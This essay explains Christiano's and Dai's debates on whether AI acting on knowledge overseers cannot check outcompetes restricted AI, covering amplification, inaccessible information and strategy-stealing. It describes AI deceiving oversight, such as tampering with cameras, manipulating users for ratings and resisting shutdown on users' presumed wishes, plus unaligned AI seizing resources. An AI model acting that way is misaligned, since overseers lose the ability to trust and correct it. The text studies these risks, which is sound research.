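# The competitive advantage of AI systems that act on knowledge no overseer can check

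## Knowledge an overseer cannot check

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Much of the work on it assumes that a person can judge whether a system's proposal is good. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in which nobody can. An AI system recommends building a particle accelerator in a certain way and supports this with an argument about physics that no physicist can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse because they do not understand it. If they refuse on those grounds, they give up this design and everything else the system could do for reasons they cannot understand, which Christiano thought might be a great deal.

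The example was hypothetical in 2018. In July 2026, the magazine Physics World ran a feature, *AI's black box problem*, in which Malone (2026) asked what happens if AI produces answers that physicists cannot or do not understand.

The *overseer* is whoever evaluates what an AI system does and decides what to reward or allow. It may be one person, a team, or a process in which people use other AI systems to help them judge. A claim or action is *checkable* if the overseer can establish its merit with the means and time available. A *restricted system* earns reward or permission only where the overseer can see for itself that the action is good, even if the overseer cannot put the reason into words. People apply this standard when they turn down the accelerator because they cannot follow the physics. An *outcome-optimized system* is one that developers train or select on measured results, whatever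 reasoning produced them. Rewarding the AI simply because the accelerator works is an example of optimizing for outcomes.

Christiano saw serious safety problems in the second policy. For example, if developers reward a system that runs a company for profit alone, they learn nothing about how it makes that profit. He also argued that restricted systems would tend to lose to outcome-optimized ones. The size of their disadvantage depends on how much useful knowledge the overseer cannot check, which in turn depends on how AI systems acquire such knowledge.

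### How training produces knowledge without reasons

Modern AI systems get most of their knowledge from training, not from developers writing it in by hand. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, run it on examples, score the output, and shift each number slightly in the direction that improves the score. They repeat this step, called gradient descent, a vast number of times. The procedure neither requires nor records a reason why a change helped. Saying that the resulting system "knows" something means only that the information is somewhere in its numbers or calculations and affects what it does.

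*Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) illustrates this with a simple procedure that searches through simple programs for one that predicts the labels on a set of images well, then runs that program on a new image. The program may rely on a particular curve that tends to appear in pictures of dogs. People have good reason to trust its answer about the new image, but only because it did well on the old ones. By contrast, if a programmer writes a program that searches for mathematical proofs and outputs only those that pass a proof checker, she can trust it after modest testing because she knows why it should work.

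People have a lot of knowledge of the first kind. Christiano's examples include the feeling that an acquaintance dislikes you and the hunch that a piece of code will be hard to maintain. Someone asked to justify such a hunch may be able to cite little beyond long experience and a decent record of being right. People also believe scientific theories because they predict well, but theories worried him less because they are usually simple enough to state and examine. A trained network is more like a very large collection of hunches.

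Christiano's essay gives an example of a method that may work without a reason anyone could find, however hard they looked. A program forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. It sets up a square table of numbers, a matrix *A*, in which each row and each column stands for a yes-or-no proposition. The entry *A*(*i*, *j*) represents the probability that propositions *i* and *j* are both true. The entries must obey certain laws of probability. For instance, if *i* and *j* together imply *k*, then *A*(*i*, *j*) cannot exceed *A*(*i*, *k*). The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the propositions has an expected value of at least zero. Among all the matrices that meet these conditions, the program picks the one with the largest determinant. It then reads off *A*(0, 0), the entry for "the market will rise."

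If these forecasts turn out well, a mathematician could give part of an argument for why tables chosen this way should tend to be accurate. But finding that argument is a separate task from finding the program, and possibly a much harder one. An intelligible version might also be far longer than the program. Christiano did not expect every good way of reasoning to have a clean, understandable argument for it, and he thought the support for even this one would come mostly from its track record.

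### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano tried to define more carefully which knowledge people can get out of a trained system. He called information *accessible* if they can either check it directly, with the help of other accessible information, or reach it by transfer. In transfer, developers train a model to give answers they can check. If the simplest model that gives those answers also gives certain others, the others count as accessible too. For example, a model that has learned to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month. Accessible information consists of what people can observe, plus everything they can reach from there by using the two routes repeatedly. All other information is *inaccessible*.

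He illustrated the difference with pairs of questions. "What will Alice say?" is accessible, since anyone can wait and listen, but "What is Alice thinking?" probably is not. Similarly, people can find out whether a machine will break tomorrow, but perhaps not whether one of its parts has damage that is hard to observe. The questions in each pair are closely connected. A model that predicts Alice's words well may contain a detailed picture of her thoughts, because the picture improves the predictions. But training rewarded only the predictions of her words, and it did not supply the additional machinery needed to turn the picture into a statement about her thoughts.

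*Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later exposition of Christiano's idea, gives a small example of how training a model to explain itself can go wrong. A model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today, based on the pattern that he refuses it every third day. But it sounds more natural to say that Bob refuses ice cream in cold weather and that today is cold. An overseer who cannot tell which explanation is true will reward the more convincing one. Over many rounds, the training may then favor a model that gives whatever explanation the overseer finds convincing.

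Arbital's *Informed oversight* uses two puzzles to show that an overseer can be cleverer than a system and still be unable to check its output. In the first, the system solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and outputs only part of its answer. The overseer can solve the Sudoku too, but mostly in ways that do not match the fragment, so it cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to any full solution. In the second, the system has to produce a picture of a cat that contains no hidden message. An overseer that cannot detect such messages must give every cat picture the same score. A comment under the article points out that the system can settle the Sudoku question by showing the rest of its solution, but has no comparable way to show that a picture contains no message, since a short demonstration can only prove that a message is there.

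*Uncheckable knowledge* is information that guides a system's actions but that the overseer can neither verify nor reliably get the system to report. The term is close to Christiano's "inaccessible" but depends more on who is checking. A laboratory with a year may be able to check a fact that an engineer with an afternoon cannot. Christiano also recognized that accessibility comes in degrees, but for simplicity he asked only whether anyone could test a claim even once during training.

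### When results can stand in for reasons

An overseer who cannot follow the reasons for an action may still be able to see its results. How much that helps depends on how soon the results arrive and how much of them the overseer can see.

In the easiest case, people can soon see whether the system's answer works. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025) describes software from the physicist Mario Krenn and his team that searches through arrangements of optical equipment. Krenn's student Soren Arlt used it to look for the best way to do entanglement swapping, a procedure that puts two particles of light that have never interacted into a shared quantum state. The software's design looked nothing like the one physicists had known since 1993, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis found that it should work. In December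 2024 a team under Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment, and it worked.

The same article has a close counterpart to Christiano's accelerator. Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology applied Krenn's software to LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves. Adhikari called the first designs "not comprehensible by people," and the team took months to understand them even after cleaning them up. The software had added a three-kilometer ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. The ring probably reduces quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive if it had used this design from the start.

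In both projects people eventually found the reason, so the knowledge was uncheckable only for a while. A formula for the density of clumps of dark matter is a purer example. Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and his collaborators got it from a machine learning model, and it fits the data better than a formula people had devised. But, as Cranmer told Quanta Magazine, "it's lacking the story about how you get there."

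Results can also come late or be only partly visible. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses economic policy as an example. A person might be able to judge a policy by looking at growth over several years, but a system that has to wait years for feedback learns very slowly. The usual response is to measure something that shows earlier. User satisfaction, for instance, may be a fair guide to whether a product benefits society in the long run. But if developers train a system hard to maximize satisfaction, it may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, and satisfaction then stops being a guide to long-run benefit.

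Like economic policy, the accelerator would arguably take years to evaluate, as large physics machines often do. Construction of LIGO began in 1994, and it detected its first gravitational wave in 2015. Overseers might not have to wait as long if models' accuracy about next week transfers to the next decade. Christiano said in 2020 that he did not know whether such transfer could provide long-term predictions.

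In the hardest case, the overseer can check neither the reason nor the result. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The overseer sees only the footage, but the prediction model contains the information that something is wrong, because it needs that information to predict the footage.

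AI systems are now very good at theoretical physics problems whose answers people can verify. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues made from solved but unpublished research problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 percent of them. A later account, Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), reports a final score of 49 out of 50 and says that the model's answers exposed mistakes in some of the human solutions. The physicists could grade the model's answers because they had solved the problems themselves and could recheck their calculations.

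Quantum gravity, the attempt to bring gravity within quantum theory, has no such check. Observing the relevant effects would take equipment far beyond present technology, and AI can generate consistent theories that nobody can test, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). At least one researcher has used GPT-6 Astra to work out a new proposal for quantum gravity, which neither an experiment nor a machine can verify. This is in one way worse than the case of the tampered cameras, where the model at least contains the missing fact. An AI system that produces a theory of quantum gravity may contain no such fact, and the overseer cannot tell whether the theory is knowledge or a good guess.

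### Strengthening the overseer

Whether knowledge can be checked depends on the overseer, so one response is to build a better overseer. *Amplification*, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the AI system itself to do this. A person with a hard question splits it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together should do a little better than a single copy. Developers then train the assistant to predict what the whole group would answer, and the person starts again with the improved copies. At first the assistant's answers are random and the person does all the work; later the person mostly coordinates. If all goes well, the final system approximates an enormous team of copies of that person, each working on a small piece of the question. A group made up of a person and AI assistants could also oversee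 a system only slightly more capable than its own members. The hope is that an amplified overseer will know whatever the system knows, a property that Christiano's 2019 essay calls *ascription universality*. Roughly, an overseer has this property if someone who learned both its beliefs and any beliefs one could reasonably attribute to the system should always side with the overseer.

The 2018 experiments tested only the training method. They used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, and a hand-written program replaced the person who would split up the questions. The assistant learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split up questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano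 and colleagues stated that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

Knowledge that rests only on a record of success is especially hard for amplification to handle. A team can divide a long argument among its members, but there is no argument to divide for the curve in the dog pictures or the stock-market table. The team would have to go back to the training data and work out what the program's internal quantities correspond to in the world. In 2019 Christiano was much more worried about opaque methods that "just work" than about systems that reason their way to new methods. By 2020 he did not find it very plausible that amplification could be enough on its own, because a system would eventually have knowledge that the copies could not produce however much they consulted one another.

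## The argument that restricted systems fall behind

If amplification cannot give the overseer everything a system knows, the overseer needs a policy for the rest. The simplest is to give a low rating to any action it does not understand. In a 2019 discussion of Christiano's essay about turning human preferences into a reward for an AI system, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, asked him what was wrong with this policy. Dai accepted that it would limit the system to the overseer's level, but thought this should be fine because amplification could raise that level later.

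Christiano asked Dai to imagine an action X that works well for reasons that are hard to discover. He thought intelligent human behavior might depend heavily on regularities like this. An overseer that rejects whatever it does not understand will not let the system take X. Amplification may eventually produce an overseer that can explain X, but by then the systems will also be more capable and will have found a more sophisticated action Y, which works for reasons that only a still more capable system could uncover. So the restricted system remains behind, because its overseer cannot yet explain Y.

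Dai suggested several solutions, one of which was that the system could explain each action. Christiano replied that an overseer sometimes needs help seeing why an action is bad, which a system arguing for its own proposal will not provide. Developers could have a second system argue the other side, which is known as debate, but nobody knew whether this would work. A system may also have learned something from complicated patterns across all its training data, and hints may not be enough to convey it to anyone else.

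Dai then suggested that the overseer might not need a reason. The system's explanation could simply be "X is empirically good, look for yourself." Christiano thought this brought back the original danger, since the system might know why an action that looked good was in fact bad. Dai also wondered whether the overseer's real disadvantage was memory. Training leaves traces of every past example in the system, while the overseer judges each action from a fixed state of knowledge. Perhaps, then, developers should let the overseer consult the training data. Christiano agreed that access to the data gave reason for hope, but he saw no guarantee that the overseer would learn from it everything that gradient descent had put into the system.

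Christiano eventually described a dilemma for the overseer. "Things like X have worked before" is an important kind of reasoning, and an overseer that refuses to use it gives up competitiveness. But using it may lead the overseer to approve actions that only appear to work, which is the danger of rewarding results.

### Whether there is always a Y

Christiano said only that amplification *might* fail to solve the problem. To see when it would fail, suppose that in each round of training an amplified overseer supervises a slightly more capable system. The system could find some valuable actions by trial that the overseer cannot confirm. X is one of these in an early round, but the overseer can confirm it in a later one. The regress continues only if every round has such actions.

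It would stop if the overseer knew, in every round, everything that the system knew. This is ascription universality, for which *Towards formalizing universality* gives an exact condition. Let *E*₁ stand for the overseer's expectations, *E*₂ for the expectations that one could reasonably attribute to the system, and *E* for those of a person judging between them. From that person's point of view, the overseer's beliefs *dominate* the system's if, for every bounded quantity *Q* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

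*E*[*Q* | Φ(*E*₁, *E*₂)] = *E*[*E*₁[*Q*] | Φ(*E*₁, *E*₂)].

Once the judge has learned Φ, its estimate of *Q* is the estimate it expects from the overseer. If the overseer gives a bridge a 90 percent chance of holding and the system's beliefs imply 40 percent, the judge uses 90 percent. Christiano wanted this to hold for an overseer only slightly more powerful than the system. He compared such an overseer to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. If such an overseer were available in every round, there would be no X.

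The condition is demanding because the overseer cannot meet it by ignoring methods it finds obscure. If a method's record gives people good reason to trust it, an overseer that does not use it is worse informed than a system that does. Christiano did not think any of the practical procedures he listed would meet the condition without additional ideas.

How easily the overseer can catch up depends on the kind of method the system has found. Suppose a search turns up a program that predicts well by deduction, starting from assumptions such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." The overseer can work out how probable the past data would be if the assumptions were true. If that probability is high, Bayes' rule makes the assumptions likely. The overseer can then follow each deduction, so programs like this don't give the system knowledge that the overseer cannot check.

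A program that predicts by simulation is harder for an overseer to learn from. It might simulate a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. The overseer can confirm that the simulation predicts well, but to learn anything about Alice it has to find "bridging" hypotheses that connect the atoms to facts about people. It could search for these and keep the ones that explain further observations. For methods like the stock-market table, the overseer may find no way to make such a connection. So the regress depends on how much of what AI systems learn is of this last kind. In 2020 Christiano considered the hopeful possibility that deduction can justify most interesting conclusions. He doubted that this would hold over the long term, but did not know how bad the problem would be or how early it would appear.

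The overseer might also be able to catch up in principle but need too much computation to do so in practice. Christiano assumed in one argument that an overseer with a computing budget of *kN*, for some small *k*, would dominate any computation that a budget of *N* could reproduce. He accepted a fixed multiple. He told Dai that developers could use an overseer that needs ten times as much computation as the system if they consulted it on fewer than one action in ten. Dai doubted that the multiple would stay fixed. To explain an opaque method, the overseer may have to untangle it and then invent a theory of why it works, and the budget for that could grow much faster than *N*. If it grew as *N*², for example, a system with a budget of 1,000 would need an overseer with 1,000 times as much, and a system with a budget of 10,000 would need one with 10,000 times as much. Better systems would then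 be harder to explain, and the regress would get worse with each round.

Dai was commenting on a post by Alex Zhu, *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* HCH is an idealized form of amplification in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of that person, who can consult further copies. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes he could not explain. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them correct. Zhu thought that step-by-step verbal reasoning could verify the results but doubted that it could reproduce the intuition behind them. But an overseer does not need to reproduce an intuition if each result comes with a proof. In mathematics, then, a system that finds theorems in ways nobody understands does not put a restricted system at a disadvantage, as long as somebody can also find the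 proofs.

Christiano agreed that an overseer may rely on an intuition just because it works. Difficulties start when the same intuition also implies things that nobody can verify. After many confirmed theorems, the overseer can still compare the hypothesis that the intuition is reliable with the hypothesis that it is reliable only where people can check. The first is simpler and deserves more belief. Dai feared that the second might still have a probability of almost 50 percent, which would be unsafe in a process that relies on such judgments many times. Christiano asked where the 50 percent came from. He added that an intuition that fails outside the checked cases is usually just wrong, and becomes catastrophic only if whatever produces it is deliberately earning trust to exploit it.

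Dai had a more general reason to expect restricted systems to lose. If the overseer understands everything a model does, and training only nudges the model in directions the overseer approves, then the overseer is in effect slowly programming it by hand. Ordinary programmers have more freedom than that, and they already lose to machine learning on many tasks. Christiano replied that the overseer only has to know the facts the model knows, not understand everything it does. His example was linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. The fitted formula probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet running the regression is much easier than choosing the weights by hand.

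This reply weakens Dai's analogy, because it shows that people can let a machine do the searching and still know what it has found. But linear regression is one of the simplest forms of machine learning, and a large network is far more likely to contain facts its users don't know. The regress is therefore a serious possibility, but the exchange doesn't establish that it happens. Even if it does, restricted systems don't have to fall *further* behind in every round. If overseers always understand an action two years after unrestricted systems start using it, restricted systems will always be two years behind.

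### The company run by A/B tests

Dai had also asked for an example of how the restriction would make a system uncompetitive. Christiano's 2020 essay on inaccessible information comes closest to an answer, though it makes the argument more broadly. He argued that people care about facts they cannot check, that some systems can nevertheless use these facts to plan, and that a system that cannot take them into account competes badly.

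If people cared only about things they could check, they could avoid the problem. Someone who wanted only a long life, and could check predictions of life expectancy, could ask an AI system which actions would prolong their life and then take them. Christiano thought that most human concerns are different. People want others to be happy, not just to smile on camera. They care about what happens in other minds, in distant places, and in a long-term future that they do not yet know how to evaluate and may need a long time to think about.

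People could put off the hardest of these questions while an AI system keeps them safe and gathers *flexible influence*, meaning resources and control that they can decide how to use later. They would need to know how well things are going now, but they would not need an opinion about the distant future. They would have to be able to ask the system which plan would leave them in a good position next year, and Christiano feared that the true answer would depend on facts they could not check.

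Christiano illustrated this by imagining a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, which means trying two versions of something on different groups of customers and keeping the one that scores better. If the company used only measures that are easy to check, it would run down everything it did not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out and its research would stop. It would be unable to hire, and it would get into trouble with regulators. He worried that people who rely on checkable measures would lose just as quickly to businesses run by superhuman AI.

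Business is a favorable case for restricted systems because society works hard to make business results measurable, but a manager still has to estimate what a patent is worth, understand who is committed to whom, and guess which knowledge and relationships will be valuable later. Christiano expected uncheckable facts to matter even more in biology, cybersecurity and finance. Even when a person can check the balance on a bank statement, they may not know who controls the account or what would happen if they tried to spend the money. An action can also produce a visible gain while doing harm that is hard to see, such as leaking important information or alienating an ally. Competitors can exploit this by offering deals with hidden harms.

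The imaginary company is an aid to intuition and not evidence, and it differs from a restricted system because the overseer of a restricted system can use judgment. An experienced engineer can see that code is getting worse without having a number for it, and developers can reward a system for work she approves of. The company fails because it ignores things its own staff can see. A restricted system would have the same trouble only with things that an AI system can see and the staff, with all their AI assistants, cannot. There may be few such things while people are still the better judges of a business, but the number grows as AI systems overtake them.

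### One goal against any goal

Christiano noted that the problem at this point might be only a missed opportunity. It becomes dangerous if someone can build AI systems that use facts that no overseer can check to pursue ambitious long-term goals that conflict with human flourishing.

A system that plans for the distant future needs a goal that developers can specify, or that training happens to instill, even though no one can check what happens that far ahead. The goal could come from transfer, since a system that has learned to predict its total reward over the next 50 minutes may also be able to predict it over the next 50 years. If not, the system might plan around some other quantity that fits naturally into the way it represents the world. Christiano thought that a system with the knowledge and machinery for long-term planning would probably use them somehow in situations very different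 from its training.

This is the basis of the asymmetry he considered the main thing working against people. To use AI for human flourishing, people need one particular quantity to be accessible, namely how well things are really going for them, whereas danger requires only an accessible goal that more influence would serve.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 50 such goals and each has a 5 percent chance of being accessible. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one goal is accessible is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, while the probability for the one that people want remains 5 percent. In reality the chances would not be independent, because whatever made one long-term goal accessible would probably make others accessible too. If either all the goals were accessible or none were, the probability of at least one being accessible would also be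 5 percent. The asymmetry is therefore greater the more accessibility depends on accidents of how each system represents the world, rather than on a general ability to make long-range predictions.

A commenter on the essay pointed out another disadvantage for cautious users. Even if a model generalizes correctly to questions nobody can check, its users cannot tell that it has, so cautious users would have to distrust correct answers along with incorrect ones. Users who simply trusted the model would have the advantage, provided that their own goals were accessible.

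An accessible goal is harmless unless some system pursues it. Christiano left open whether anyone would want to build such a system or would be likely to build one by accident.

### Strategy-stealing

A competitive handicap would matter less if people controlled most of the world's resources and could keep them. In 2019 Christiano examined an argument that they could. Suppose AI systems with goals of their own control 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, had argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each as effective at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep 99 percent in total. Taylor's theorems are narrower than this argument. One applies only to a very specific kind of game, and another assumes a coalition of a certain size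 that knows the other players' strategies in advance.

Christiano called the underlying idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous one that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. For example, if the AI has a good plan for making money, people can have their own AI carry out the same plan and put the money in a different account.

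The name of Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption comes from game theory. In certain symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy instead. Christiano meant that people's AI systems would find good plans by whatever procedure the other AI uses to find its own, so they would not need to watch it and copy. One reader took him to mean copying, and objected that a gunfighter who waits to copy his opponent's draw would be shot before he could use it.

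Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. For example, an AI that does not need a livable planet can threaten people with a plague, and they cannot make the same threat in return. People also want things besides influence. If they put only a tenth of their resources into shaping the future, an AI that puts in everything could end up with nearly 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. Christiano concluded that the assumption was not really true but was close enough to be a useful starting point. At least one reader found the list a convincing case that the assumption was mostly false.

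He thought the most important failure was that people may be able to build capable AI systems but not align them. This could happen if, for example, AI systems know things that people cannot check. Suppose that plan A would fill the world with paperclips, and that a similar plan, A\*, would put people in a good position to flourish. If an AI system can tell that A leads to paperclips but nobody can tell that A\* leads to flourishing, people will not know to choose A\*, even though it is available to them and would match A.

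Dai thought the assumption had a more basic problem. Christiano wanted AI systems to be *corrigible*, which roughly means that they help people stay informed and in control and accept correction. He expected systems that satisfy their users' short-term preferences to behave this way. But Dai argued that users make mistakes and may not notice that a technology, a reputation or a strategic location will turn out to be valuable. An AI that defers to its users makes the same mistakes, while its rivals plan with superhuman skill and exploit those mistakes. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human player can see that the opponent is getting the better position but can do nothing about it except hand every move to another AI that plays purely to win.

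Christiano replied that he meant something more like "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of it" than "start a car company." That would leave the AI free to find the best way to make money. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower preferences, such as wanting to schedule an appointment for Tuesday. Christiano seemed to Dai to use "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that his design was safe and broadly when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were only for a step in training, in which a system learns from a more capable overseer. He said the AI that people finally use would learn from a still smarter overseer, whose opinions about which resources are worth having would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know.

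He also said that by preferences he meant "preferences-on-reflection," roughly what users would want if they understood the situation properly. This helps with competitiveness because the AI no longer has to repeat a user's mistakes, but it makes corrigibility less certain. Dai pointed out that if the AI believes its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it may resist when the actual user tries to switch it off. Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that is not corrigible, and said that developers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway as a precaution.

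In 2020 Dai asked whether these preferences-on-reflection might themselves be inaccessible. Christiano agreed that they might, because they depend on how good a situation really is, and people may be unable to get that judgment out of a system. He also agreed that if unaligned AIs realize that some resource is valuable, and aligned ones either do not or cannot connect it with what their users want, then developers have failed to build a competitive aligned AI. In his 2019 answer to Dai, he had assumed that an aligned AI could use everything its rivals knew on its users' behalf. By 2020 he was treating this as the unsolved problem, though he said that he had not become more pessimistic about alignment overall and was trying to pin down the hard cases.

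### What the argument needs for each conclusion

Together, the 2019 exchanges and the 2020 essay give an argument with eight premises:

1. Some actions work well for reasons that the overseer cannot discover in the time available.
2. A restricted system has to do without those actions.
3. Strengthening the overseer does not end the problem, because more capable systems keep finding new actions of this kind.
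4. These actions would help a good deal in gaining money, security or other resources.
5. Somebody is able and willing to run systems without the restriction.
6. What people want depends on facts they cannot check, so they cannot safely give an unrestricted system a measurable target.
7. Some unrestricted systems pursue long-term goals that conflict with what people want and that more influence would serve.
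8. Nobody stops those systems.

The weakest conclusion is that people who insist on restricted systems miss opportunities. This requires only that some useful actions exist that the overseer cannot understand, and that a restricted system cannot take them (premises 1 and 2). It would be true even without competition. A government with the world's only advanced AI that rejected the accelerator would still lose whatever the accelerator might have discovered. If better overseers eventually catch up, the loss is temporary.

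A stronger conclusion is that markets will push developers toward unrestricted systems. This requires that the missing actions be valuable to a competitor, that some competitor be willing to use them (premises 4 and 5), and that customers or investors reward the extra performance more than the restriction. Even perfectly obedient AI systems would create this pressure if they performed better. The regress in premise 3 makes the pressure permanent, but a temporary gap may be enough, because a firm can go bankrupt while it waits for its overseers to understand X. The strength of the pressure depends on the size of the handicap, which Christiano did not estimate.

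The strongest conclusion is that people lose control of most of the world's resources to AI systems that do not share their goals. It requires all the premises behind the conclusion about market pressure, plus the last three. Premise 6 is easy to overlook but necessary, because if people wanted only things they could measure, they could run outcome-optimized systems themselves and compete on equal terms. Premise 8 is the one that deliberate action could most easily make false. Christiano himself observed that a majority does not have to match a minority's strategy if it can prevent the minority from carrying it out. A law or an agreement could therefore keep people in control even if everything the argument assumes about AI systems were true. However, the majority would have to notice the danger in time, and a minority that knew this would have a strong reason to hide.

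Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was then summarizing new work in the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that uncheckability was the main source of the danger. He called the idea of inaccessible information important but deceptively hard to reason about. He often thought of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning still works when people apply it for much longer and to questions far from any they have checked. He found it reasonably likely that an AI system's reasoning would also keep working under those conditions. If it does, a system can reason well about what is good for people even where nobody can check the answer, and the main risk is that it will apply its reasoning to some other goal.

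Shah's doubt applies mostly to the strongest conclusion. It makes that conclusion depend less on premise 6, about what people can check, and more on premise 7, about what the systems are trying to do. He had a similar reservation about strategy-stealing. He agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99 percent of resources and were not fighting among themselves would probably keep their share. But he was unsure how the world would reach that position, because he usually worried about scenarios in which people deploy unaligned systems without having solved alignment.

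If Shah is right, an AI system that shares people's goals could safely act on knowledge that nobody can check, and its developers would not need to restrict it. But they would need to know that it shares those goals, and its overseer may not be able to check that either.

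## How large the disadvantage could be: a worked model

A small model can illustrate what determines the size of a restricted system's handicap. Its inputs are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real AI system.

### Choosing the best of n options

Suppose an AI system has *n* options, such as 100 designs for a product, and can carry out only one. Each option is worth *A* + *I*, where *A* is the part of its value that the overseer can check and *I* is the part that the overseer cannot. Across the options, *A* and *I* each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, so an option's value is how much better or worse it is than a typical one. The two parts are independent, so knowing an option's *A* does not help predict its *I*. An unrestricted system sees both parts and picks the option with the highest total. A restricted system picks the option with the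 highest *A*, because that is all its overseer can confirm.

Suppose *A* + *I* is measured in units that give it a standard deviation of 1, and let *r*², the checkable share, be the share of its variance that comes from *A*. *A* then has a standard deviation of *r*. Let *m*(*n*) be the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The unrestricted system gets *m*(*n*) on average. The restricted system gets an average *A* of *r* × *m*(*n*), and the *I* that comes with it averages zero, because choosing by *A* amounts to choosing *I* at random. So the restricted system averages *r* times as much as the unrestricted one, whatever *n* is.

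Psychologists who study hiring have known this result since the 1940s. *A new coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) restated an earlier finding that the gain from choosing people by a test score, as a fraction of the gain from choosing perfectly, equals the correlation between the test and actual performance. This holds provided that the two have similarly shaped distributions and a linear relationship. In the model, *A* is the test score, *A* + *I* is actual performance, and *r* is the correlation between them.

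According to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, *m*(100) is about 2.51. If 64 percent of the variance is checkable, *r* is 0.8 and the restricted system gets 2.01 instead of 2.51. If only 25 percent is checkable, *r* is 0.5 and it gets 1.25, which is still half of the possible gain.

The restricted system can make up the difference by considering more options, but it may need a great many. It has to find an *n*′ large enough that *r* × *m*(*n*′) = *m*(*n*). Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a convenient formula for samples of up to 100 million:

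*m*(*n*) ≈ (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴.

To match a rival that chooses among 100 options, a system with 64 percent checkable needs *m*(*n*′) = 3.13, which takes about 700 options. With 25 percent checkable it needs 5.02, which takes about 2.2 million. The same calculation for other values of *n* gives:

| Options the unrestricted system considers | Options needed to match it, 64% checkable | Options needed to match it, 25% checkable |
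|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 570 |
| 100 | 700 | 2.2 million |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 13 billion |

The multiple rises as the rival searches harder, from 2.3 to 7 to 23 when 64 percent is checkable. The best of *n* draws improves very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln *n*) for large *n*, so *n*′ grows roughly as *n* to the power 1/*r*². The work of oversight therefore grows faster than the system, as Dai feared, even though the overseer here explains nothing and only looks at more options.

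### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that *A* and *I* are independent, and the results change a lot if they are not. When *A* has a standard deviation of 0.5 and *I* has one of 0.87, independence makes 25 percent of the variance checkable. The restricted system then gets 50 percent of its rival's value and needs about 2.2 million options to catch up. If the correlation is +0.5, options that look good tend to have hidden merits too, so the restricted system gets 78 percent and needs only about 900 options. If the correlation is −0.5, it gets only 9 percent. Below about −0.58, the options that look best are worse than average, and searching harder lowers the expected value of the option chosen. Negative correlations are likely when somebody is trying to mislead the overseer, as in Christiano's example of competitors who offer deals with hidden harms.

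The disadvantage also depends on the shape of the distributions. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes this point about language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, where the benefit depends on how the scores are distributed as well as how accurate they are. Suppose that *A* is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, but that *I* is a hidden bonus of 10 for one option in 100 and zero for the rest. About half of the variance is checkable, so the normal model would give the restricted system 71 percent of its rival's value. It actually gets about a third (2.5 against 7.3, measured from the average option), because the unrestricted system usually finds an option with the bonus. A restricted system therefore does worst when a few options are far better than the rest for reasons that only the AI can see.

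The overseer in the model also never misjudges *A*, though simple mistakes would not change much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a score that equals the true value *X* plus independent noise *Z*. If both are normal, each extra point of score brings Var(*X*)/(Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)) extra points of true value on average, so more searching always helps. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the correlation between score and value tends to zero among the very highest scores, even where the value keeps rising.

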